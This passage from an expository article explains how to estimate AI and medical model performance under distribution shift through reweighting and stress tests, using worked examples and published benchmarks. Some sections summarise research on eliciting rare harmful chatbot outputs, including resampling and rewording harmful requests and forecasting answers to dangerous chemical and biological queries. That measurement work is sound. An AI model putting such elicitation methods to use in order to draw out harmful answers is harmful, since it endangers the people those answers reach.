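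The evaluation set will often lack the prompts with these large weights. Prompts longer than 8 make up 1.8% of the projected distribution but only 0.034% of the evaluation mix, so a set of 1,000 test items has about a 71% chance of containing none. A chatbot that fails on every prompt longer than 8 and on no others has an error rate of 1.8% under the projection. With the exact weights, the estimated error rate will be zero in 71% of evaluation sets and average 6.4% in the rest. The estimate is right on average, but any single one is likely to be far off. Refitting the weights to each set doesn't supply the missing prompts, because it reaches the target mean by giving moderately long prompts more weight.

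Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest weight as a share of the total, and give 1% as an example threshold. The largest share is 0.5% in the running example, but about 2% in a typical set of 1,000 here, which is high enough to trigger a warning. Chatterjee and Diaconis also describe a case where the check misses the problem. Suppose the evaluation mix has a very large number of equally common inputs, and one of them makes up half of deployment. Until that input turns up in the sample, all the observed weights are equal.

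A more basic difficulty is that the mean does not determine how often extreme lengths occur. Deployment lengths might instead follow a Lomax distribution, which has a much heavier tail. With shape 3 and scale 4, the mean is again 2, and the share of prompts longer than x is (1 + x/4)^−3.

| Longer than | Evaluation mix | Projection | Lomax with the same mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
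| 8 | 0.034% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 2 in a billion | 0.0045% | 0.46% |

Two mixes can be close overall and still differ greatly in the region where a system fails. The relative entropy of the Lomax distribution from the projection is only 0.07 nats, but the projection has half as many prompts longer than 8 as the Lomax distribution, and a hundredth as many longer than 20.

### When there is no least-changed mix

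If the evaluation mix itself follows this Lomax distribution, with mean 2, and the target mean is 3, no tilt meets the target. Any positive multiplier makes exp(ξx) grow faster than the density falls, so the tilted distribution would have an infinite total and can't be scaled to 1. A negative multiplier would lower the mean. Dymetman treats whether a suitable tilt exists as a separate question.

There is no I-projection of any other form either. One can raise the mean to 3 by moving a few prompts very far out, and the further out they go, the fewer it takes:

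| Extra share of prompts | Longer than | Relative entropy, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 150 | 100 | 0.065 nats |
| 1 in 1,500 | 1,000 | 0.011 nats |
| 1 in 15,000 | 10,000 | 0.0016 nats |

The relative entropy can get arbitrarily close to zero, but it is exactly zero only for the original mix, whose mean is 2. *Entropic Projections and Dominating Points* (2007) describes Csiszar's generalized I-projection, which is a limit of this sort and is a true I-projection only if it satisfies the constraints. Here the limit is the original mix, which does not satisfy them.

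*The Information Projection in Moment Inequality Models* (2021) proves that the projection exists under a mild condition on the tails of the permitted distributions, involving the quantity raised to a power slightly above 1. For prompt lengths, a fixed limit on the average of length to the power 1.5 would stop the extra share from moving to ever longer prompts. A similar difficulty occurs in finance. Breuer and Csiszár (2013), in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, extend their earlier work on worst-case losses to "pathological cases" in which the usual exponential solution isn't guaranteed.

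An evaluator's software wouldn't reveal the problem, because any finite set can be reweighted to meet a target mean below the length of its longest item. But the estimate depends heavily on the longest items. Take 1,000 prompts spread evenly across the quantiles of the Lomax distribution. The longest has a length of about 46, and 23 are longer than 10. If the chatbot fails on exactly those 23, its unweighted error rate is 2.3%. Reweighting the set to raise its mean length to 3 gives an error rate of about 5.6%. If the longest prompt had a length of 100, with everything else the same, the estimate would be about 3.8%, because that one prompt would supply much of the extra length.

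Collecting more data doesn't solve this problem, because as the set grows, fewer and longer prompts supply the extra length and the estimate drifts back towards 2.3%. Models limit prompt length, which guarantees that an I-projection exists, but the answer then depends on that limit and on prompts near it, which the evaluation set may not contain.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to set targets for the shares of extreme inputs instead of their average. Suppose the makers learn that 5% of deployment prompts will be longer than 10. The 23 long prompts in the Lomax example then each get a weight of about 2.2, and the estimate for the chatbot that fails on all of them is 5%, however long the longest is. Such targets always have an I-projection if the original mix contains some inputs on each side of the line. With the exponential lengths, a target for the share of prompts longer than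 8 could not be met in the 71% of evaluation sets that contain none, which at least reveals the gap. This remedy requires knowing the tail share, however. Prompts beyond the line also keep their original proportions relative to one another, so most of their weight may still fall on prompts only slightly longer than 10.

Capping the weights makes an estimate more stable but introduces bias. If the makers of the second chatbot cap every weight at 3 and rescale, the standard error falls from 1.8 to 1.3 percentage points, but the estimate falls from 11.25% to 9.2%, and long prompts make up only 44% of the weighted set instead of 50%. If the projection is right, the cap makes the estimate less accurate overall, because it adds 2.1 points of bias and reduces the standard error by only 0.5 points.

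Kimura and Hino describe two gentler methods from model training. One raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. The other divides the new distribution by a blend of the old and new ones, which keeps the weights below a fixed ceiling. Both make the estimate more stable but also bias it. In the running example, taking the square root of each weight gives an estimate of 7.4%. Like soft constraints, caps and flattening usually lower the estimate when the shift makes the inputs harder.

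For small shifts, *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) avoids density ratios by using a second-order approximation of how the loss changes with the size of the shift. Applied to the multipliers in the running example, the approximation gives an error rate of 10.9%, close to the exact 11.25%. It is much less accurate when failures lie in a tail, because it replaces exponential growth in the weights with quadratic growth. For the chatbot that fails only on prompts longer than 8, it gives 0.44%, while the exact rate is 1.8%.

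Bootstrapping helps measure the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it. The evaluator draws 1,000 items from the evaluation set with replacement, finds new weights that meet the targets, records the weighted error rate, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of these error rates is an approximate confidence interval. In the running example, it is about 8% to 15%.

Each bootstrap round should refit the weights. Otherwise the resampled set misses the targets by chance, which adds variation that the real procedure doesn't have. In the running example, skipping the refit would raise the standard error from 1.8 to 1.9 points. If the targets come from a sample of deployment inputs, each round should also resample those inputs. With 400 of them, this adds less than 0.1 points. The bootstrap can't produce a failure that isn't in the original set, so if no item failed, every round gives zero and the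 interval runs from zero to zero. That case requires the upper limits for clean results.

Grading more of the rare inputs reduces the uncertainty. If the makers grade 150 more long non-English prompts and the error rate stays at 30%, the standard error falls from 1.8 to 1.1 points. Each of the 200 long non-English prompts should then start with a weight of one quarter, so that together they still count as 50 in the original mix. Otherwise the extra prompts would change the association between length and language that the projection starts from.

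Oversampling requires some idea of where the failures are. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, also warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during an evaluation. This applies especially to agents that can act on real systems.

### Trying the same input again

A language model's answers are usually random, so a single attempt at a prompt is a noisy measure of the conditional error rate on it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful response from it. The number of responses also affected which model looked safer, since Llama-3.1-8B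 did no worse than Qwen2.5-7B on single responses but did worse over many.

Making so many attempts takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweight the answers by how likely the original model was to produce them. This is importance weighting applied to outputs instead of inputs. It matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to identify harmful answers.

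Repeated attempts help a weighted estimate only if the chatbot's results vary between attempts at the same prompt. Suppose the makers run each of the 50 long non-English prompts ten times. If the chatbot has a 30% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the prompt, the standard error falls from 1.8 to 0.9 points. If it always fails on 15 of the prompts and never on the others, the extra attempts don't reduce the standard error, because the uncertainty comes from which prompts are in the set.

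Real models' failure rates seem to vary a great deal between prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. Constraint features such as length and language would hardly capture these differences, so we may learn little about the worst prompts by testing a few of each kind.

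### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Another approach is to extrapolate from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with the probability p that a prompt produces some bad behaviour, which can be informative even if the behaviour never occurs in testing. They score each prompt as −log(−log p) and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. They then extend the line to rarer prompts.

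For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1 in 10,000. Here −log p falls by a third with a tenfold increase in rarity. If that trend continues, p will be about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

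The method assumes that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. It therefore estimates the effect of having more prompts, while reweighting estimates the effect of changing the mix. In principle, one could combine them by using cumulative weights instead of ranks. But if the highest-scoring prompt has a weight of 5, it represents one deployment prompt in 200 instead of one in 1,000, so the line has to extend further to reach the extremes.

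Even without a shift, the forecast requires two more assumptions, which Schwarzer and Niekum state. The line must stay straight far beyond the observed scores, and the evaluation set must include the kinds of prompt that score highest in deployment. In one of their experiments, the most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, so the line described only the milder attacks, but a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. They also tested eleven models on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each prompt by the probability that the response began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven.

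A shift in the inputs makes the problem worse. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, at a large enough deployment size, the highest scores under two distributions can differ by any amount, however small the relative entropy between the distributions. The two length distributions above show how this can happen. One prompt in a million exceeds about 28,000 tokens under the projection and about 396,000 under the Lomax distribution.

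If common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can be reliable. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its highest risk scores follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs a large set of scored inputs, including examples of the rare kinds. The forecast then applies to the retrained model, not the one the evaluator originally tested.

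## How accurate have such estimates been when checked?

To check an estimate, researchers have to measure the system's performance on the target and see whether the estimate came closer to it than the unadjusted figure from the original data. An estimate that is off by one percentage point is useful if the unadjusted figure is off by ten, but not if the unadjusted figure is also off by one.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals can rarely share patient records but often publish summary tables. El-Hay and Yanover reweight the patient records they have to match such tables. They call these records "internal" and the unseen ones "external".

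They measure performance by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who later had the predicted event, such as a stroke, than to a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In a weighted sample, each such pair counts in proportion to the product of the two people's weights.

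The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people. Doubling every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, although the predictions would be badly wrong. So an accurate estimate of the AUC is encouraging, but doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the error rate.

### Simulated patients

El-Hay and Yanover first simulated people with ten features, a yes-or-no outcome and a hidden health variable that made the features correlated. They trained a model on the internal population. For the external population, they supplied the mean and variance of each feature, separately for people with and without the outcome. None of these 40 figures describes how the features are correlated.

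They then varied how much those correlations differed between the two populations. These are averages over 200 simulations with samples of 5,000 people:

| Change in correlations | Relative entropy | Internal AUC | External AUC | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.41 nats | 0.841 | 0.726 | 0.011 |
| Medium | 1.37 nats | 0.850 | 0.735 | 0.019 |
| Strong | 4.04 nats | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.043 |

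The internal AUC was about 0.115 too high in all three cases. Reweighting removed roughly 90% of that error when the correlations changed little and 60% when they changed a lot.

The error probably grew partly because of chance, not only because information about correlations was missing. A relative entropy of 4.04 nats reduces the entropy-based effective sample size from 5,000 people to about 90, which leads to more chance error.

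The relative entropy rose along with the error here, so it served as a warning sign. This was possible only because the simulated change also altered the features' variances, which were among the targets.

### Real patients

El-Hay and Yanover next used British primary-care records of people with ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease. The task was to predict who would need intestinal surgery or die within three years. They divided the English patients by age, trained a model on one part and estimated its AUC on the other:

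| | Internal patients | External patients | Complications, internal | Complications, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patients as the target | 5,577 aged over 34 | 1,933 aged 34 or under | 16.1% | 7.3% |
| Older patients as the target | 5,616 aged 64 or under | 1,894 aged over 64 | 8.1% | 30.8% |

They left age out of the features because, with it included, the internal data wouldn't have covered the external patients at all. Leaving it out also simulated a hidden cause of the shift. Over 200 random divisions of the internal data into training and test sets, the estimates were generally close to the real external AUC for both a linear model and one built from decision trees. The benefit was clearest for the younger patients, where the internal AUC was furthest from the external one.

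Models trained in England and tested in Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland gave similar results, with estimates much closer to the actual AUC than the internal AUC was. These are fairly easy tests, because all the patients came from one database with one way of recording diagnoses.

The stroke test was harder. It used three existing scores that predict stroke in women with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Another research team had published the scores' AUCs in several outside databases, along with the patients' ages, other illnesses and smoking history. El-Hay and Yanover reweighted British patients to match those characteristics. For one score, ATRIA, the estimate's 95% confidence interval contained the published AUC in three of six databases. In two of the other three, the estimate was still closer to the published AUC than the unadjusted British figure was. Results for the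 other two scores were similar.

Some of the misses may have come from differences in how the outcome was defined in the two settings, which reweighting patients by their characteristics can't correct. Strokes are often missing from the primary-care records of patients who died, so El-Hay and Yanover counted deaths as strokes in the British data. They also made several other changes to the published study's definitions.

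### Five American databases

*Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2023) reports a larger benchmark, using five American databases of people taking medication for major depression. The smallest held about 206,000 people and the largest 3.3 million. The models predicted whether a person would have a fracture, a seizure, diarrhoea, insomnia or gastrointestinal bleeding for the first time within a year. Each database in turn supplied the training data, and the other four served as targets. Across the five outcomes, there were 100 transfers for each type of model.

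One type of model used only age and sex, and the other added 84 features from the person's medical history. For each type, the researchers matched only the features the model used, again with separate figures for people with and without the outcome.

For most of the larger models, the estimated AUC was closer to the real one than the internal AUC was. But for some transfers the program gave no estimate, because its checks suggested that the internal data didn't cover the target. One check rejected the whole estimate if any feature's weighted average differed from its target by more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Coverage could fail because some of the populations were very different. In the database of retirees, 97.2% of people were 65 or older, compared with 0.7% in one of the databases of working people and their families.

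Estimates for the age-and-sex models were less accurate. In some transfers, the estimate was further from the real AUC than the unadjusted figure was. For some of these transfers, the checks had prevented an estimate for the larger model. The two populations evidently had differences in medical history that couldn't be detected from age and sex. Because the program had only these two characteristics to match, it could meet its targets and return a bad estimate without warning.

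El-Hay and colleagues also estimated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). These estimates were very accurate for both types of model. The researchers call this intriguing and plan to explore it. It is probably partly because the outcomes were rare, affecting 0.3% to 4.6% of people across outcomes and databases. If 1% of people have an outcome, a model that gives everyone a 1% risk has a Brier score of 0.0099, and even a good model scores only slightly better. The score then depends mostly on how common the outcome is, which the method can take as a target.

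El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2025), in *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, again used five large American data sources, with each serving in turn as the internal one. They summarise the results by the 95th percentile of the error, meaning that 95% of estimates were at least this close:

| Measure | What it captures | 95th percentile of the error |
|---|---|---|
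| AUC | ranking | 0.03 |
| Calibration-in-the-large | average predicted risk compared with how often the outcome occurred | 0.08 |
| Brier score | squared error of the predicted probabilities | 0.0002 |
| Scaled Brier score | improvement over giving everyone the average risk | 0.07 |

The last two rows suggest that the outcomes were again rare. The error is only 0.0002 before scaling, but it is far larger once the score is scaled to remove the effect of the outcome's frequency.

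*Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 when researchers tested a model on outside patients. If other medical models lose about as much, an AUC estimate within 0.03 would usually be accurate enough to reveal the larger falls, but could miss much of a fall of 0.05.

### The help that outcomes give

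These results are hard to apply to a stress test because they rely on separate figures for people with and without the outcome. Those figures describe both the mix of inputs and how inputs relate to outcomes in the target, and producing them requires recorded outcomes from the target.

Suppose a model predicts stroke from high blood pressure alone. In two hospitals, 10% of patients have a stroke and 44% have high blood pressure.

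| Share with high blood pressure | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who have a stroke | 80% | 44% |
| Patients who don't | 40% | 44% |
| All patients | 44% | 44% |
| AUC of the model | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The model does no better than chance in Hospital B, where its AUC is 0.50. An evaluator at Hospital A who knew only Hospital B's overall shares would find that they already matched Hospital A's, leave every weight at 1 and estimate an AUC of 0.70. If the evaluator knew the shares for each outcome group, the estimate would be the correct 0.50.

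The simulations by El-Hay and Yanover included a change of this sort. Only two of the ten features directly affected the outcome. In the external population, one of these effects was a fifth as strong as in the internal population, and the other was four fifths as strong. The chance of the outcome for a person with given features therefore differed between the populations, which breaks the assumption that only the inputs change. Much of the 0.115 fall in AUC probably came from this difference, and reweighting to match targets for the inputs alone would have missed it.

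For the chatbot, outcome-split statistics might be the share of long prompts among requests it should refuse and the share among requests it should answer. Evaluators who only suppose that half the prompts will be long don't have these statistics. El-Hay and colleagues suggest using statistics that aren't split by outcome to study how a population's make-up affects performance. This use is much closer to a stress test, but the accuracy they report in 2023 is for outcome-split statistics.

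### Text and images

The experiments by Chen and colleagues come closer to an input-only test, because MANDOLINE takes its targets from an unlabelled sample.

In one experiment, a model classified faces as male or female. The researchers made 30% of the target images blurry, compared with 1% of the original ones, and used blurriness as the only constraint feature. One of their two models was right on 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones. In another experiment, a model classified online comments as toxic or not, and the researchers changed how often the comments mentioned each of eight identity groups. The table gives the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points:

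| Method | Faces | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.74 | 1.62 |
| MANDOLINE | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Classifier on the full representation | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.76 | 1.25 |
| Least-squares density ratio | 1.76 | 0.39 |

The classifier learns to tell original inputs from target inputs, and the weights are computed from its predictions. Chen and colleagues note that these weights are the same as KLIEP would give on the same features. The second and third rows therefore both use exponential tilts, but MANDOLINE tilts on a few hand-picked features, while the classifier tilts on the many numbers a neural network uses to represent each input. Tilting on the hand-picked feature gave better estimates for the faces, while tilting on the full representation gave better estimates for the comments.

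MANDOLINE was also accurate with imprecise features. Its error was 0.10 points when simple word searches, such as for "man" or "men", replaced the human annotations of identity groups.

These shifts were easy in one respect, because the researchers created them by changing the frequency of exactly the features that MANDOLINE received. Within each group, the target inputs were about as hard as the original ones, so the weights could account for most of the change in error rate.

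A more natural test used two collections of sentence pairs, SNLI and MNLI. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI draws on one genre of text and MNLI on many, and nobody built the difference between them to suit a list of features. Chen and colleagues tested eight publicly available models:

| Method | Average error | Largest error |
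|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 6.2 points | 15.6 points |
| MANDOLINE | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| Classifier on the full representation | 5.5 points | 17.9 points |

MANDOLINE removed only about two fifths of the average error but did much better on the worst case. When the researchers merged "contradicts" and "neither" into one answer, its average error was 1.6 points, against 3.0 without adjustment. The three other weighting methods all did worse than no adjustment on that measure.

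Unusually, the constraint features here recorded which answer the model gave and how uncertain it was, rather than describing the text. Each model therefore got its own weights, whereas in the chatbot examples one set of weights serves every system. Such features can reflect anything that makes the model less certain, even if nobody thought to name it, but they help less if the model is confidently wrong.

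The estimates were also good enough to compare models. They put 25 of the 28 pairs in the right order by real accuracy (a rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of 0.786). The three mistakes involved the three best models, whose accuracies were within a percentage point of one another.

### How much the choice of features matters

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much the estimate can depend on which features the evaluator thinks of. The target was HANS, a test set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first, as in "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer." The second sentence follows from the first in half of the HANS pairs, but in 98.3% of the SNLI pairs with this much overlap.

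SNLI alone would thus have had very few examples of the hard cases, so the researchers moved 1% of HANS into the original set. They then added constraint features one at a time:

| Constraint features | Average error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | 16.9 points |
| + rough signs that the second sentence doesn't follow | 11.8 points |
| + sentence structure | 6.9 points |
| + the model's uncertainty | 5.9 points |
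| + a classifier that separates the two sets | 0.6 points |

Matching only word overlap, the most obvious difference between the two sets, still left an error of 16.9 points. This matching gave more weight to overlapping pairs in general, most of which were SNLI pairs whose second sentence follows from the first.

The classifier probably succeeded because the original set now contained some graded HANS pairs, which the classifier could pick out and give most of the weight. The estimate would then rest mainly on a small graded sample from the target, which is in effect the remedy of grading new items.

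The researchers could see the error shrink because they had the correct answers for HANS. An evaluator without those answers would have five different estimates and couldn't tell from the calculation alone which was best.

Automatically generated features can also work reasonably well. Chen and colleagues used a simple automatic method to estimate three models' accuracy on other texts from their results on film reviews. The average error was 0.2 points for Amazon reviews, 3.1 for altered film reviews, 3.8 for Yelp reviews and 4.7 for Twitter posts. Accuracy fell by as much as 23 points between the original and target sets in this group of tests, so these errors are comparatively small.

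### A separate tilt for each label

Can unlabelled inputs also reveal a change in how inputs relate to labels? Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting*, tried to make this possible by giving each label its own tilt. The weight of an item with features T(x) and correct label y is

w(x, y) = exp(θ_y·T(x) + α_y),

where θ_y is the list of multipliers for label y and α_y is a constant for that label. The method chooses these numbers so that the weighted original inputs, with all labels pooled together, resemble the unlabelled target inputs.

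The extra freedom makes the solution ambiguous. With two labels, the method may be able to tilt each label's inputs to take the place of the other's, and the pooled inputs would look the same either way. Maity and colleagues prove that there is only one solution if each label has some inputs that never occur with any other label and the features vary enough among those inputs.

They tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most of the original images show land birds on land or water birds on water. The researchers trained 120 classifiers and chose one for each target by weighted accuracy. The table compares this with choosing by unweighted accuracy. The rank correlation measures how well each score orders the 120 classifiers by their real accuracy on the target.

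| Target images | Accuracy of chosen model, weighted | Accuracy of chosen model, unweighted | Rank correlation, weighted | Rank correlation, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of bird on land | 81.9% | 85.4% | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Both on their unusual background | 74.1% | 61.6% | 0.75 | −0.52 |
| Both on their usual background | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Both kinds of bird on water | 75.7% | 73.7% | 0.36 | −0.32 |
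| All four combinations | 85.6% | 80.3% | 0.66 | 0.26 |

The weights helped most with the unusual backgrounds, where the unweighted scores tended to favour the wrong models. Such images made up only 5% of the original set, but slightly more than 80% of them were among the tenth of images with the largest weights. Reweighting made the choice of model worse when both kinds of bird were on land.

The rank correlations in this table measure how well a method orders the 120 classifiers, not how close its accuracy estimates are. A method could order them all correctly and still overestimate every accuracy by ten points. The results also varied with the starting point of the calculation. For the target with all four combinations, the rank correlation of 0.66 is an average over ten starts, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Minimum-relative-entropy weights don't depend on the starting point, because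 the function being minimized has a single lowest point.

### Samples that leave people out

Liu and colleagues tested entropy balancing and raking, using target statistics that were not split by outcome. They treated 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large American health study, as the target population. They drew biased samples from this population, for example by making people with certain incomes, kinds of insurance or levels of education more likely to be included. They trained models on these samples to predict diagnoses and tried to estimate the models' performance on the whole population. They also ran the same kind of test on fully simulated data.

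They measured performance by log loss, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual outcome), so higher is worse. Entropy balancing matched the means and variances of the recorded features, and raking matched the shares in each category.

Liu and colleagues compared both methods with an upper bound of their own. The bound needs more information, because it uses the joint distribution of some of the characteristics that affect who gets into the sample. For the other such characteristics, it assumes the least favourable values. These are the results when pairs of characteristics could jointly affect selection:

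| Method | Average error, simulated data | Not too low, simulated data | Average error, All of Us | Not too low, All of Us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy balancing | −0.01 | 50% | −0.01 | 74% |
| Raking | −0.01 | 50% | −0.01 | 79% |
| Upper bound | +0.06 | 90% | +0.06 | 97% |

The "not too low" columns give the share of cases in which the estimate was at least as high as the real loss, or only very slightly below it. An upper bound should score close to 100%, but a good point estimate should be too low about as often as too high. Entropy balancing and raking had a lower average error than the bound.

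However, their errors tended to be optimistic, and some were larger in size than the average of −0.01. On the simulated data, the middle 90% of entropy balancing's errors ran from −0.05 to 0.02. Liu and colleagues included only tasks where the loss rose by at least 0.03 between the biased sample and the full population, so an estimate that was 0.05 too low could miss a rise of that size entirely.

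When each characteristic affected selection separately, both methods had an average error of 0.00 on the simulated data. This fits the theory, since targets for single features contain no information about pairs. The pattern was less clear in All of Us, where the average error was −0.01 in both versions.

In all these tests, the researchers decided who entered the sample, and selection depended only on recorded characteristics. They also tried a shift they hadn't created, from the patients of a single Boston hospital to the participants in All of Us, using models that predicted high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. The upper bound closely matched the real increase in loss, and the reweighting methods did substantially worse. Two tasks are weak evidence, and the researchers had again picked tasks where the loss rose by at least 0.03, which favours a deliberately pessimistic method. But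 the result suggests that methods with small errors on simulated selection may have larger errors on real differences between institutions.

### Constructed shifts and natural ones

The share of the unadjusted error that reweighting removed is a rough way to compare tests that use different measures:

| Test | Origin of the shift | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | researchers changed the frequency of the matched features | 93% |
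| Blurry faces | researchers changed the frequency of the matched feature | 91% |
| Simulated patients, weak change in correlations | researchers changed features and outcomes, and matched both | 90% |
| Simulated patients, strong change in correlations | as above, but with large changes that the targets didn't describe | 62% |
| SNLI to MNLI, two possible answers | two separately built collections | 47% |
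| SNLI to MNLI, three possible answers | two separately built collections | 42% |

The estimates were most accurate when the target statistics described nearly everything that had changed. In the tests with faces and comments, the researchers could guarantee this because they had made the change themselves. The medical benchmarks used real differences between databases, but they relied on statistics split by outcome, which an evaluator of a new system usually lacks. The HANS test could not work without some graded items from the target set.

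The chatbot's makers have less information than the researchers had in any of these tests. They know two input marginals but have no unlabelled sample and no information about correct answers. The closest comparison is with the age-and-sex models in the five-database benchmark, where reweighting sometimes made the estimate worse even when it used figures split by outcome.

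## How is a stress test built, and what does a worst-case search add?

A stress test repeats the reweighted estimate for a series of increasingly large shifts. A single estimate covers only one assumed shift. The chatbot's makers may have guessed that shift wrongly, or may want to know how quickly the chatbot gets worse as the inputs change.

Bank supervisors have long run stress tests by specifying shocks to underlying risk factors and tracing the effects through a portfolio or a network of banks. According to *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026), the main difficulty is that a useful scenario has to be both severe and plausible. An evaluator who specifies the shift in advance can keep it plausible but may overlook a worse one. Searching for the worst shift will find a severe one, but it may be one that could never happen.

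### Moving the targets by stages

To stress-test a named shift, the evaluator chooses the constraint features, moves their targets towards the supposed values by stages, and computes new weights at each stage. Here is the second chatbot's result for equal steps in both targets, continued one step past the shift its makers expect:

| Share long | Share non-English | Relative entropy | Estimated error rate | Standard error |
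|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 0 nats | 4.9% | 0.7 points |
| 33% | 30% | 0.05 nats | 6.7% | 0.9 points |
| 42% | 40% | 0.17 nats | 8.8% | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0.37 nats | 11.25% | 1.8 points |
| 58% | 60% | 0.63 nats | 14.0% | 2.4 points |

Each step adds more errors than the one before, because long non-English prompts, which have a 30% error rate, become common faster than either feature does alone.

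Changing one feature at a time makes a simpler graph but misses the added effect of changing features together. Raising only the share of long prompts to 50% adds 1.7 percentage points to the error rate, and raising only the non-English share to 50% adds 3.2. Raising both to 50% adds 6.35 points, more than the 4.9-point sum of the separate increases.

The slope of such a curve has a simple formula. Qiu (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Multiplicative Updates*, a theoretical paper on investment portfolios, works out how each weight changes as a target moves. For a single feature, it follows that the error rate rises at a rate of

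(weighted covariance of the feature with errors) / (weighted variance of the feature).

The derivative of the estimated error rate with respect to a target is the slope of a straight line fitted to the errors in the weighted set. With several features, the slopes are the coefficients of a multiple regression. In the example, one more percentage point of non-English prompts adds 0.11 points to the error rate at the start and 0.155 points when both shares are 50%. The makers can see which target they most need to get right without solving the problem again. Qiu also uses these derivatives to follow a path of targets in small steps, predicting the multipliers for each step from those of the last.

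### Stress curves on real data

Features have different units, so Bachoc and colleagues put them on a common scale from −1 to 1. At 0, the feature keeps its original mean. At 1, the weights raise the mean to the feature's 95th percentile in the original set, and at −1 they lower it to the 5th. The researchers compute the weighted error rate at 21 evenly spaced points on this scale, one feature at a time.

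Bachoc and colleagues tried this on the Adult income dataset, using three classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, and tested them on about 6,400 people. Of the five numerical features they stressed, raising average education and raising weekly working hours increased the error rate most for all three classifiers, and longer hours had the largest effect. They suggest this is because people with high incomes usually work long hours, but so do some people with lower incomes.

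The curves also show effects that a single importance score would not. Raising the average age increased the share of people the classifiers labelled as high earners, but only up to a certain age.

Nobody compared these curves with results from a population that really was more educated or worked longer hours. The researchers ran a check on a million simulated records, and the curves recovered the signs and order of the coefficients in a known model, but this tested the model's predictions, not its error rate under a real shift. The experiment identifies the features to which the error rate is sensitive under the least-changed reweighting, but it doesn't establish how accurate the heights of the curves are.

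The percentile scale can also extend further than the data can support. In the earlier example of exponentially distributed prompt lengths with a mean of 1,000 tokens, the 95th percentile is about 3,000 tokens, so the curve would end at three times the original mean. Once the mean reaches 2,000, the average squared weight is infinite, which affects the last five of the ten upward steps. Yes-or-no features cause a different problem. If 25% of prompts are long, the curve runs from no long prompts to only long prompts. If only 4% of prompts have some feature, both percentiles are zero and the curve can't go up at all. It makes more sense to choose the range for yes-or-no features by hand.

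Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, use the conditional limit theorem to justify treating the least-changed mix as the plausible version of a shift. If you draw many large samples from the old mix and keep only those that happen to meet the targets, the prompts in those samples will closely follow the I-projection. The I-projection is therefore the typical way of meeting the targets by chance. But real shifts have causes, and a new market may change things that chance alone would not have changed.

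### The worst mix within a limit

A worst-case search sets only a limit, k, on the relative entropy and looks for the highest error rate within that limit. This approach also has precedents in finance. Breuer and Csiszár measure the risk of relying on a wrong model by the largest expected loss among all distributions within a set distance of the best guess. In *Robust risk measurement and model risk*, Glasserman and Xu (2014) start from a baseline model and find the worst error in measured risk that a constrained deviation from that model could cause.

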